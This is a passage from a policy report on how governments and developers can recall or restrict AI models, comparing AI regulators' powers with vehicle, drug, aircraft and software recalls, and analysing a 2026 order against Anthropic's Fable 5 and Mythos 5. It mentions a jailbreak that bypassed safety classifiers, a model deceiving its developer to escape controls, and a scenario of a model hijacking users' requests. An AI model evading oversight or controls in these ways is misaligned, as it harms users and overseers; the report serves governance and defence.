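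The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the Italian authority asked what data its chatbot collected, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run them without sending the company any data.

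South Korea's privacy commission took the milder step of recommending a pause. DeepSeek agreed to stop new downloads in February 2025, while existing users kept their access. The commission found that the company had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its practices.

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked access to it within their borders. Unlike an EU recall, such a block does not need the developer's cooperation, but users could get around it with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

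All five restrictions concerned what a company did with personal data or what images it let people make. A privacy regulator might find a reason to act against a model with dangerous hacking skills, since the traffic that Anthropic stores from Fable 5 includes personal data. But the company could then correct its privacy notices and bring the model back with its hacking skills intact.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a recall power. It puts safety duties on developers of the largest models and lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach.

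### China

China checks generative AI services before the public gets them and can suspend them afterwards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the rules, which took effect in August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

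The assessment is mostly about content, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws could still pass. The first category of risk in the underlying technical standard is content that violates "core socialist values". The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer.

If a provider breaks the rules, Chinese authorities can order it to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The regulator can also have services from abroad blocked. Local offices have used the suspension power on small companies. In 2024 an office in Chongqing made an AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days because it had produced banned content. A company can ask for an administrative review or sue, as with other official penalties.

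These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not clearly cover a developer that publishes weights for the rest of the world to download, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. For people outside China, that is the more important kind of release.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the most experienced government testers, but it cannot stop a release. It works by agreement with developers, and it can warn ministers, tell the developer or publish its findings. When it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic was still free to launch the model. Companies may show more to a tester that cannot punish them, but they can also refuse to take part.

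Under the Online Safety Act, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service that breaks its duties on illegal content. As passed in 2023, the Act covers only some chatbots, mainly those that let users share content with each other or that search the web. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close this gap.

The UK Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. In October 2023 the commissioner threatened Snap with such an order over its chatbot, My AI, and dropped the matter after Snap carried out a fuller risk assessment.

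For a model that could help someone attack the power grid, the British government might have to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act allows ministers to make emergency regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law is not enough. As a safeguard, the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Parliament wrote the Act for events such as floods and terrorist attacks, and ministers would have to argue that software on an American server amounts to an emergency.

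### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, separately from the federal review of new models. Both require companies to report incidents, but neither lets an official order a model off the market.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a plan for handling such incidents and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

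The definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The bypass that led to the June order would almost certainly not have qualified, because it had hurt nobody. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Nobody was injured, and the clause on deception excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

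New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislatures in both states had passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban. A state official who learns of a dangerous model through one of these reports can therefore fine the developer for reporting late, but has to rely on the developer or the federal government to switch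 the model off.

### Who can order what

| Jurisdiction | Who may order | Trigger | Appeal | Used on an AI service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | EU courts | No |
| Italy | Data protection authority | Breach of privacy law | Italian courts | Yes, on ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| South Korea | Privacy commission; science minister under the AI Basic Act | Breach of privacy or AI law | Courts | DeepSeek paused downloads on the commission's advice |
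| Indonesia and Malaysia | Communications ministry; communications regulator | Illegal content | Courts | Yes, on Grok |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Breach of the generative AI rules | Administrative review or courts | Yes, on small services |
| United Kingdom | A court at Ofcom's request; Information Commissioner | Illegal content; breach of privacy law | Higher court; tribunal | No known case |
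| California and New York | Nobody under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | None | None | No |

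## How do recalls work for cars, drugs, aircraft and software?

Recalling an AI model is new, but US regulators routinely handle recalls of other products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) processed 1,073 in 2024, according to its report *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). People often keep the recalled product. The owner of a recalled car, for example, usually gets it repaired for free. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to give it a better classifier rather than shut it down.

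Four well-known cases show how much the procedures differ:

| | Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Philips breathing machines, 2021 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Kaspersky antivirus, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles | Foam breaking down inside the machines | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Fear of Russian spying and sabotage |
| Evidence | 956 crashes, comparison with rival cars | Complaints and laboratory tests | Wreckage and satellite tracking | Russian law, the software's access to computers |
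| Who decided | Tesla, under pressure from NHTSA | Philips, with later orders from the regulator | The regulator | Commerce Department |
| Severity | Grid of harm and frequency | Class I, the most serious of three | No fixed classes | No grades |
| Remedy | Software update | Repair or replacement | New software, wiring changes, pilot training | None; sales and updates stopped |
| Appeal | Federal district court | Agency hearing for some orders, then court | Federal appeals court | Written reply before the ban, then court |
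| Check | Count of updated cars, review of later crashes | Contact with customers | Tests on every plane | Penalties for sellers who ignore the ban |
| End | Reports for at least six quarters | When the regulator closes the recall | Order lifted after 20 months | No end date |

### Cars

NHTSA finds most defects by collecting reports. It receives more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers must also regularly report deaths, injuries, warranty claims and faults. Staff then rank each suspected defect on a grid by how badly it could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice it in time, and how often it has happened. On the agency's sample grid, a fault that can kill without warning reaches top priority at the second of five frequency levels, while one that gives warning and causes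 moderate injuries reaches it only at the fifth.

If the evidence looks serious, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, followed by an engineering analysis if it needs more tests. It can then ask for a recall or, after hearing the manufacturer's side, order one. The manufacturer can contest the order in court. Under *49 USC 30121*, the government can make the manufacturer warn owners in the meantime, in a notice that includes a statement that the manufacturer disputes the finding.

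NHTSA seldom has to go that far. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to act after discussing the data. The law also requires manufacturers to report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about it.

The Tesla case did need an investigation, which took 28 months. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began with eleven incidents in August 2021 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes, which its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down. The agency set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in these crashes.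 Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react.

The agency also compared Autopilot with rival systems and found that it was an outlier, because it checked the driver's attention only weakly yet let drivers use it in many situations. The defect, then, was that the car did too little to stop people from misusing it.

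In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla did not accept this analysis but agreed to a recall to close the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, but no owner had to bring one in because Tesla sent a software update over the air. The update made alerts more prominent, added attention checks, and suspended drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly ignored the road.

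According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 89.7% of the recalled cars had the fix by the first quarter of 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The average for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 was 65.8%. Most of those recalls required a visit to a dealer, and NHTSA cannot force owners to go.

A high completion rate doesn't prove that the fix works. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024) because 20 further crashes and its own tests of updated cars had raised doubts about the fix. Part of the fix applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily turn it off.

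Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer parallel to a hosted model, because the company owns every car and can update them all. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 of them because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that every affected car already had the new software.

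The fix reached every car, but violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November, after the update. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars obeyed the law. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A developer that retrains a classifier could have the same problem, so it would need to keep testing after every server had the new version.

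Waymo also used a temporary fix in May 2026, when it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all the cars had the fix by the time it filed the report.

### Drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes, defined in its *Recalls Background and Definitions*. In Class I, the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. In Class II, the harm may be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone. The degree of hazard helps determine how widely a company must warn people and how thoroughly it must check that they got the warning. At the strictest level of checking, the company contacts every customer that received the product. Lower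 levels allow it to contact only 10% or 2% of them, or none.

Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. The FDA prefers this because recalls are generally quicker and more efficient than formal proceedings. But companies know they may face legal action if they refuse. FDA's *Recalls* (2008) uses the word "recall" only for products that the agency would otherwise take such action against, for example by seizing them. The FDA can also order recalls of medical devices, food and tobacco. For most drugs it can't, so it has to persuade the company, go to court or withdraw its approval of the drug.

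The FDA orders a medical device recall in two stages. It first tells the company to stop distributing the device and to warn doctors to stop using it. The company can get a hearing within ten days, and the FDA decides only afterwards whether to require a recall. This lets officials act on early evidence without making their first judgement final.

In June 2021 Philips recalled more than five million breathing machines, many of them used to treat sleep apnoea. Foam inside the machines could break down, and users might inhale the particles. The FDA classified the recall as Class I. Nine months after the recall began, the agency decided that Philips had not reached enough patients and ordered the company to notify them. In 2024 a court-approved agreement barred Philips from selling new machines of this kind in the United States until it met a list of requirements.

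By early 2024 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, including 561 that involved deaths. A report does not prove that the foam caused the harm, and Philips's own later tests suggested serious harm was unlikely. Patients on ventilators could not simply switch them off while experts debated the risk, so Philips told them to consult a doctor before making any changes. The June order made no such provision for defenders using Mythos 5.

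### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type within hours, but it was one of the last major regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

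After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA made airlines add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency expected the instructions to contain the risk until the software was ready, but a second plane crashed before then. China grounded its 737 MAXs the next day. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

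The FAA's mistake is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is complete. The agency overrated a temporary safeguard even though it had a design it could inspect, a numerical estimate of the risk and a recent disaster, which is more evidence than officials have when they assess a jailbreak.

The grounding order set no end date, but in August 2020 the FAA proposed conditions for lifting it and invited comments. It made the conditions final in November. Airlines had to install software that compares two sensors, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each newly built MAX. Other countries decided separately. European regulators cleared the plane in January 2021, while Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January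 2023.

A narrower fault led to a much shorter grounding. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. It approved a set of inspections less than three weeks later, and each plane could fly again once it passed them.

### Software

In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software after deciding that Russia could force the company to hand over customers' data or plant malicious code through its updates. This was technically plausible because antivirus software needs deep access to a computer. No accident had prompted the ban, and the department did not have to show that Russia had done either of these things. Before issuing the ban, it sent Kaspersky its preliminary findings and considered the company's reply. Kaspersky denied being a threat and offered to let outsiders verify its updates, but the department concluded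 that no such arrangement would be enough.

Under the ban, Kaspersky had to stop making new sales to Americans on 20 July, but it could keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September. Antivirus software that gets no updates soon misses new threats, so an overnight cutoff would have left customers exposed to ordinary criminals. The delay was a sensible compromise for a danger that officials thought serious but not immediate. Leaving the updates running for 100 days would have been reckless if the company had been about to plant malicious code.

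Customers could legally keep the software after September, though it would protect them less and less. Kaspersky moved about a million of them to another company's product, UltraAV, and many were surprised that it installed automatically. The switch kept them protected, but it also demonstrated the control over customers' machines that had worried officials.

### Who may handle dangerous drugs and germs?

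Two older American schemes are more like vetted access to AI models than like a recall. In both, the government leaves something dangerous in use but controls who may handle it.

Since 2007, the FDA has had a general power to require special risk programmes for drugs whose benefits justify keeping them on sale despite a serious hazard. Isotretinoin, for example, clears severe acne but can cause grave birth defects. Doctors, pharmacies and patients have to enrol in its programme, iPLEDGE. A patient who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test every month, gets at most a 30-day supply, and has seven days after the test to collect it. The pharmacy must get authorisation from the system before handing over each supply.

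The manufacturers run and pay for iPLEDGE, and must periodically assess whether it works and report to the FDA. Patients or their insurers pay for the tests and appointments. The programme's record is mixed. In the 2010s, the FDA still received reports of more than 200 pregnancies a year among users, and when a new website failed in December 2021, many patients couldn't get their medicine.

The FDA can also end such a programme. In 2025 it dropped the one for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously reduce white blood cells, after deciding that compulsory reporting of blood tests was no longer needed for safe use. Anthropic's limit on searching for software flaws similarly loosens as other models improve.

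The Federal Select Agent Program covers about 60 germs and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department run it. A laboratory registers for up to three years at a time. The government inspects it, and it must also inspect itself every year. It needs approval before sending a listed germ to another laboratory, and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Registration is free, but the laboratory pays for locks, training and record-keeping.

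The programme also requires everyone with access to have a clearance based on an FBI background check, which they must renew at least every three years. Those who cannot get one include felons and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism. Those nationals are a far smaller group than the June letter covered. Anthropic leaves approved organisations to do most of the checks on their own staff. The FBI's model would close that gap, but it would be slow and expensive at the scale Anthropic has in mind.

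Vetted people can still do harm, whether deliberately or by mistake. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later expert review found the scientific evidence alone inconclusive. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it was dead.

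*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well if they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. The report is about how developers should protect their own systems, but the same criteria apply to access programmes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have requirements and can close accounts. Their weak point is verification, because outsiders rarely see whether approved customers follow the rules.

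### Do these systems suit AI models?

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw and restore than a car. Anthropic cut off all its users within hours, whereas 23,728 Teslas still lacked the update two years after the company's recall. Officials can so reasonably pause a model briefly on weaker evidence than they would need to ground a fleet.

Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars. The owner of a recalled car has a reason to accept a free repair, but someone who has downloaded a powerful model gains nothing by replacing it with a weaker one. Stopping updates, which made Kaspersky's software less useful over time, would also achieve little because model weights keep working without them.

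The Tesla case is the best precedent for treating a jailbreak as a defect. NHTSA held the company responsible for foreseeable misuse, and the remedy was to strengthen the controls while leaving the feature in place. But a driver who looks at a phone is only careless, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak will study the new safeguard and search for a way around it. A fix that works at first may therefore fail within months, even if the model has not changed.

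A dangerous model also differs from a car with faulty brakes because customers may want the capability that makes it dangerous. A penetration tester, for example, buys access to Mythos 5 because it can write exploits. Isotretinoin is a better analogy, since the drug is both useful and dangerous and the FDA controls who gets it. But isotretinoin mainly endangers the patient's own pregnancy, and the patient learns of the risk beforehand, whereas a misused model harms strangers, as a stolen pathogen would.

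Competing products also matter more when a government recalls an AI model. When airlines grounded the 737 MAX, passengers flew on other planes that didn't have the faulty software. If a government withdraws one AI model, its users, including any attackers, can switch to another with similar capabilities. NHTSA requested data from Tesla's competitors and found that Tesla was an outlier, which strengthened the case for singling it out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department published no such comparison, and Anthropic's own tests suggested that its model was not an outlier.

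The evidence behind a recall is the hardest part to copy for AI models. A car crash leaves wreckage, a police report and usually an insurance claim. A computer break-in may go unnoticed for months, and even a careful investigator may not be able to tell whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. The developer's logs are often the best record, and the developer decides who sees them.

NHTSA had a milder version of this problem with Tesla. The company automatically received data mainly from crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. But the agency could fill the gaps with complaints, police records and its own inspections. No AI regulator has comparable sources, and California's narrow reporting duty is too new to make up for that.

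An investigation as long as the one into Tesla would also be too slow, because it would far outlast the roughly five-month lead that vetted access gave defenders. The FAA's emergency orders are a better guide to the speed required, but the FAA can draw on decades of crash investigations when it decides whether a fault is likely to recur. Officials placing an AI model on NHTSA's grid could estimate how much harm its misuse might do, but they would have to guess how often misuse happens.

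## What measures can be taken against a model already in use?

A developer can restrict a hosted model in many ways without switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank IAPS, sorted the options into five groups nearly three years before the government acted against Fable 5. The table lists them in rough order of severity. Its speeds are estimates for a developer that has prepared, because the IAPS report gives no timings.

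| Measure | How the developer does it | How fast | What it stops | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks certain accounts, or keeps access only for an approved list | Minutes for one account, hours for a list | Known abusers, or everyone not on the list | Work of innocent users in a blocked group | Restore the accounts |
| Limit volume | Caps prompts, users or applications | Minutes | Large-scale attacks and mass copying of answers | Heavy use, and agents that run for hours | Raise the cap |
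| Restrict features | Filters answers, shortens the text the model can take in, stops customers from retraining it | Hours for a crude filter, days or weeks for a good one | A particular dangerous ability | Harmless requests that look similar | Loosen the filter |
| Restrict uses | Bans high-stakes applications, disconnects web browsing and other tools | Hours for tools, weeks for a rule that customers must follow | Accidents where mistakes are costly | Products built around the banned use | Reconnect the tools after testing |
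| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or deletes the model | Hours | All use on servers the developer controls | Everything built on the model | Switch it on again, unless the developer deleted it |

O'Brien and colleagues call this a toolbox, because a developer can combine measures and apply each to only some users. In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets users send more prompts per hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Some people use the agents to steal trade secrets and to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

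A cap like that works against misuse that takes many prompts. It would have done little against the Fable 5 bypass, because an attacker who gets one working exploit may not need a second answer.

Restricting a feature is more precise but harder to do well. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the report, this doesn't remove the underlying ability, so a later jailbreak may bring it back. Cruder changes disrupt more uses. For example, if a developer halves the amount of text a model can take in, every prompt above the new limit fails.

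Shutting a model down is least disruptive soon after launch. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic replies, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Few products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many products relied on it.

They therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Automatic triggers make sense when a failure spreads faster than people can react. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But if the triggers go off too easily, staff start to ignore the alarms, or the company withdraws its model unnecessarily.

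### What has to exist beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-phase procedure from cybersecurity:

1. **Prepare.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and trains a response team.
2. **Monitor.** It retests the model after release, searches traffic for misuse and collects reports from users, researchers and the press.
3. **Act.** It contains the damage, for example by closing an account, then looks for a fix and alerts the government and other developers.
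4. **Recover.** It tests the fix, preferably with outsiders, restores service and works out why nobody caught the fault earlier.

Acting quickly depends mostly on preparation. The developer must first be able to control access everywhere the model runs. If a cloud company or business partner holds the weights, its contract should require it to carry out restrictions, and both sides need to know whom to call at night. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. while the chief executive is asleep. The night-shift leader can shut it down because they already have that authority under the playbook.

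The developer also needs a fallback it has tested with its customers, and a list of those who can't safely lose service. It can then phone a hospital and email an ordinary subscriber. Service contracts often promise a minimum uptime, so they should make an exception for emergencies. Otherwise, the developer has a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early.

Later studies suggest these preparations are still incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company's promise to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", because the company doesn't say what would trigger the removal or how it would work. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version with notice and, in a catastrophe, close the whole platform. It found that four vendors offered them only in part. Google's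 cloud, however, has specific terms for revoking access to Claude Mythos, Fable and recent Opus models.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends separate playbooks for developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators. These would cover decisions such as when to cut off programming access or return to an earlier version. It also recommends testing the playbooks in exercises before the industry adopts them. The exercises would be particularly useful for fallbacks, because a company may otherwise not discover that its backup model can't do the job until it has to switch.

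### The June case, step by step

Anthropic had more options before it received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 than it had afterwards. According to Herrera and Nolan, that afternoon, before the letter, the government wanted the company to fix the bypass or remove the models. After the letter, any measure Anthropic took had to keep every foreign national away from both models unless the company got a licence.

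| Measure | Available that evening? | When Anthropic used it | Estimated cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter classifier | A crude one, probably; not enough to satisfy the letter | 1 July, in a retrained version | More coding requests go to a weaker model |
| Sending all Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 | Probably | Only for flagged requests | Everyone gets a weaker model, but most work continues |
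| Limiting Mythos 5 to listed organisations | Yes, but it needed the government's permission after 5:21 p.m. | 26 June | Small for those listed, total for the rest |
| Nationality check | No | Not used | Delays for everyone, and foreign users lose access |
| Shutdown | Yes | By about 10 p.m. on 12 June | More than 18 days without Fable 5, and two weeks or more without Mythos 5 |

The tighter classifier matched the reported fault most closely. Anthropic took more than two weeks to produce a good one, including tests and talks with the government. A crude one would have been quicker to produce but would have annoyed users. The Amazon researchers had presented their request as ordinary repair work, so catching every such request would have meant diverting a large share of normal debugging.

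Even so, diverting requests would have disrupted most users much less than a shutdown. At launch, the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions. If an emergency version had diverted three times that share for 18 days, it would have affected fewer sessions than three days of full shutdown, assuming steady use. Users whose requests were diverted would also have received an answer from Opus 4.8. Programmers would have been disrupted more than the average user.

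Anthropic could also have sent every Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8, since it already did this with flagged ones. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so this would have been legal even after 5:21 p.m. It would have cut off access to whatever extra hacking skill officials feared in Fable 5, though people could still have repeated the Amazon test, because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Anthropic left its older models running and people could switch by hand, so automatic routing would mainly have helped customers whose software called Fable 5 by name.

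Limiting Mythos 5 to a list of users was practical because the government had already approved one. Anthropic could also quickly remove a single user, as a source close to the company says it did with the South Korean telecommunications firm. If the government was mainly worried about who had Mythos 5, removing the doubtful users would have addressed that with almost no disruption to the others.

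Anthropic could have improvised every measure on the list except a nationality check. It described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and collecting passports from even a small share of them would take weeks. Blocking whole countries is faster, and OpenAI did this in Italy in 2023. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, treats regional pauses as a standard type of response. But a regional block depends on a user's location, so it would miss foreigners inside the United States, whom the letter also covered. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality.

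Pausing Fable 5 alone on Friday afternoon might have been the least disruptive choice. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, also thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down, despite calling the affair "about as stupid as it could have been". A weekend's pause would have let vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5 and let Anthropic decide when to bring Fable 5 back. It might not have satisfied officials, though, since according to another account they wanted both models offline.

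When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic limited subscribers on most paid plans to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. A developer unsure of a fix could use a similar cap to restore access to a model gradually, though Anthropic does not describe its own limit as a safety measure.

### When a hospital or power company depends on the model

A chatbot can stop mid-answer without much harm, but an agent, which carries out tasks through other software, may be halfway through something important. Suppose a hospital's agent has cancelled a drug delivery but not yet ordered the replacement. If the developer cuts off the model at that moment, the hospital has no order, and its staff may not know.

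*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every tool with a reversible effect should have a matching command that reverses it, and that the agent's documentation should name that command. An emergency switch can then run these commands automatically, for example to restore a delivery that the agent cancelled. Some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, have no such command. It makes sense for a person to approve those before the agent acts, whether or not anyone expects a recall.

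Returning to an older model is also harder in a physical system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which studies robots and similar machines, notes that a web service can simply send its traffic to the previous version. A machine's operator must restore the old version and then check again that it follows the right rules. A power company would have the same problem if its agent had changed grid settings since the older model last ran. The older model might treat a line as live while a repair crew is working on it.

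Customers have to do some of this preparation themselves. After the June shutdown, the research firm Gartner advised companies to rank every affected process by how critical it is, how independently the AI acts, how easily people can undo its actions and how much the process depends on that model. Gartner said they should then separate the work that another model can take over from the work that needs the strongest one. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

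O'Brien and colleagues add two fallbacks for safety-critical work: ordinary software without AI, and human operators. A hospital, for example, can fall back on people only if it still employs enough staff who know how to do the job. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they consider it safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

Another option is to exempt critical users from the recall. Whether this is wise depends on what has gone wrong. A hospital that keeps its own access adds little danger if strangers are jailbreaking the public version, but if attackers are good at stealing accounts, the exemption gives them a reason to target the hospital. In a third scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts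 and keep using the model.

If the model itself is at fault, users exempt from a shutdown may be most at risk. In the story of the model that hijacks requests, approved customers stay connected after the first automatic shutdown, and about 15% of the answers they get are still unrelated to what they asked. The company eventually cuts them off too, and won't go back to its earlier models until it knows whether they behave the same way.

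The length of notice could also depend on the reason for the recall. OpenAI emails customers before it retires an old model and gives them time to move, but an emergency recall can't wait that long. For a jailbreak, the developer could cut off the public at once and let registered critical users keep the model for perhaps 72 hours. During that time they would disconnect any tools they didn't need, have staff approve the agent's actions, and move to their fallback. If they needed longer, the developer could renew the period after checking their accounts. For a fault in the model, the notice should last only as long as it takes to stop unfinished tasks safely.

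Before an emergency, a hospital would have to register a contact who answers at night and show that it had practised the switch. An order based on nationality would also need to exempt the hospital's foreign staff by default, as the letter of 26 June did for foreign employees of the listed organisations. Otherwise, the hospital could keep its model but lose some of the staff who know how to supervise it.

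### Weights that people have already downloaded

*Deployment corrections* leaves out open-weight models because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. During those eleven days, Moonshot could have used any of the paper's measures. Once the weights were public, it controlled only the copies on its own servers.

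Governments can still make downloaded models harder to find, host or sell. These measures mostly protect the model's users, for instance from flawed code. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The measures do much less to protect people from an attacker who already has a copy.

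**Removal from hosting sites.** A government can order a site such as Hugging Face to take down a model, which stops casual users and people who haven't heard of it yet. The order doesn't affect existing copies, and sites in China can keep offering the files. It may also miss modified versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that people can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

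**Orders to cloud providers.** The Commerce Department could use the power it used to ban Kaspersky to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to do this. The department could name a developer such as Moonshot, as it named Kaspersky, or ban a whole category of technology, as it did with Chinese software and parts for internet-connected cars in January 2025. In 2025 the administration also considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

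Such an order would restrict large models more than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. DeepSeek has published versions of R1 small enough for a laptop, and a cloud order would barely affect those. Nor would it stop companies with their own servers or customers of foreign clouds. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce.

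Cloud companies can also help after an attack. They know who rents large amounts of computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they check the identity of such customers and give the police a direct line for reporting misuse. That could help investigators find out who ran a model, even when its developer has no logs. Criminals can ignore Kimi K3's licence, but it gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts, because any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first sign a separate agreement.

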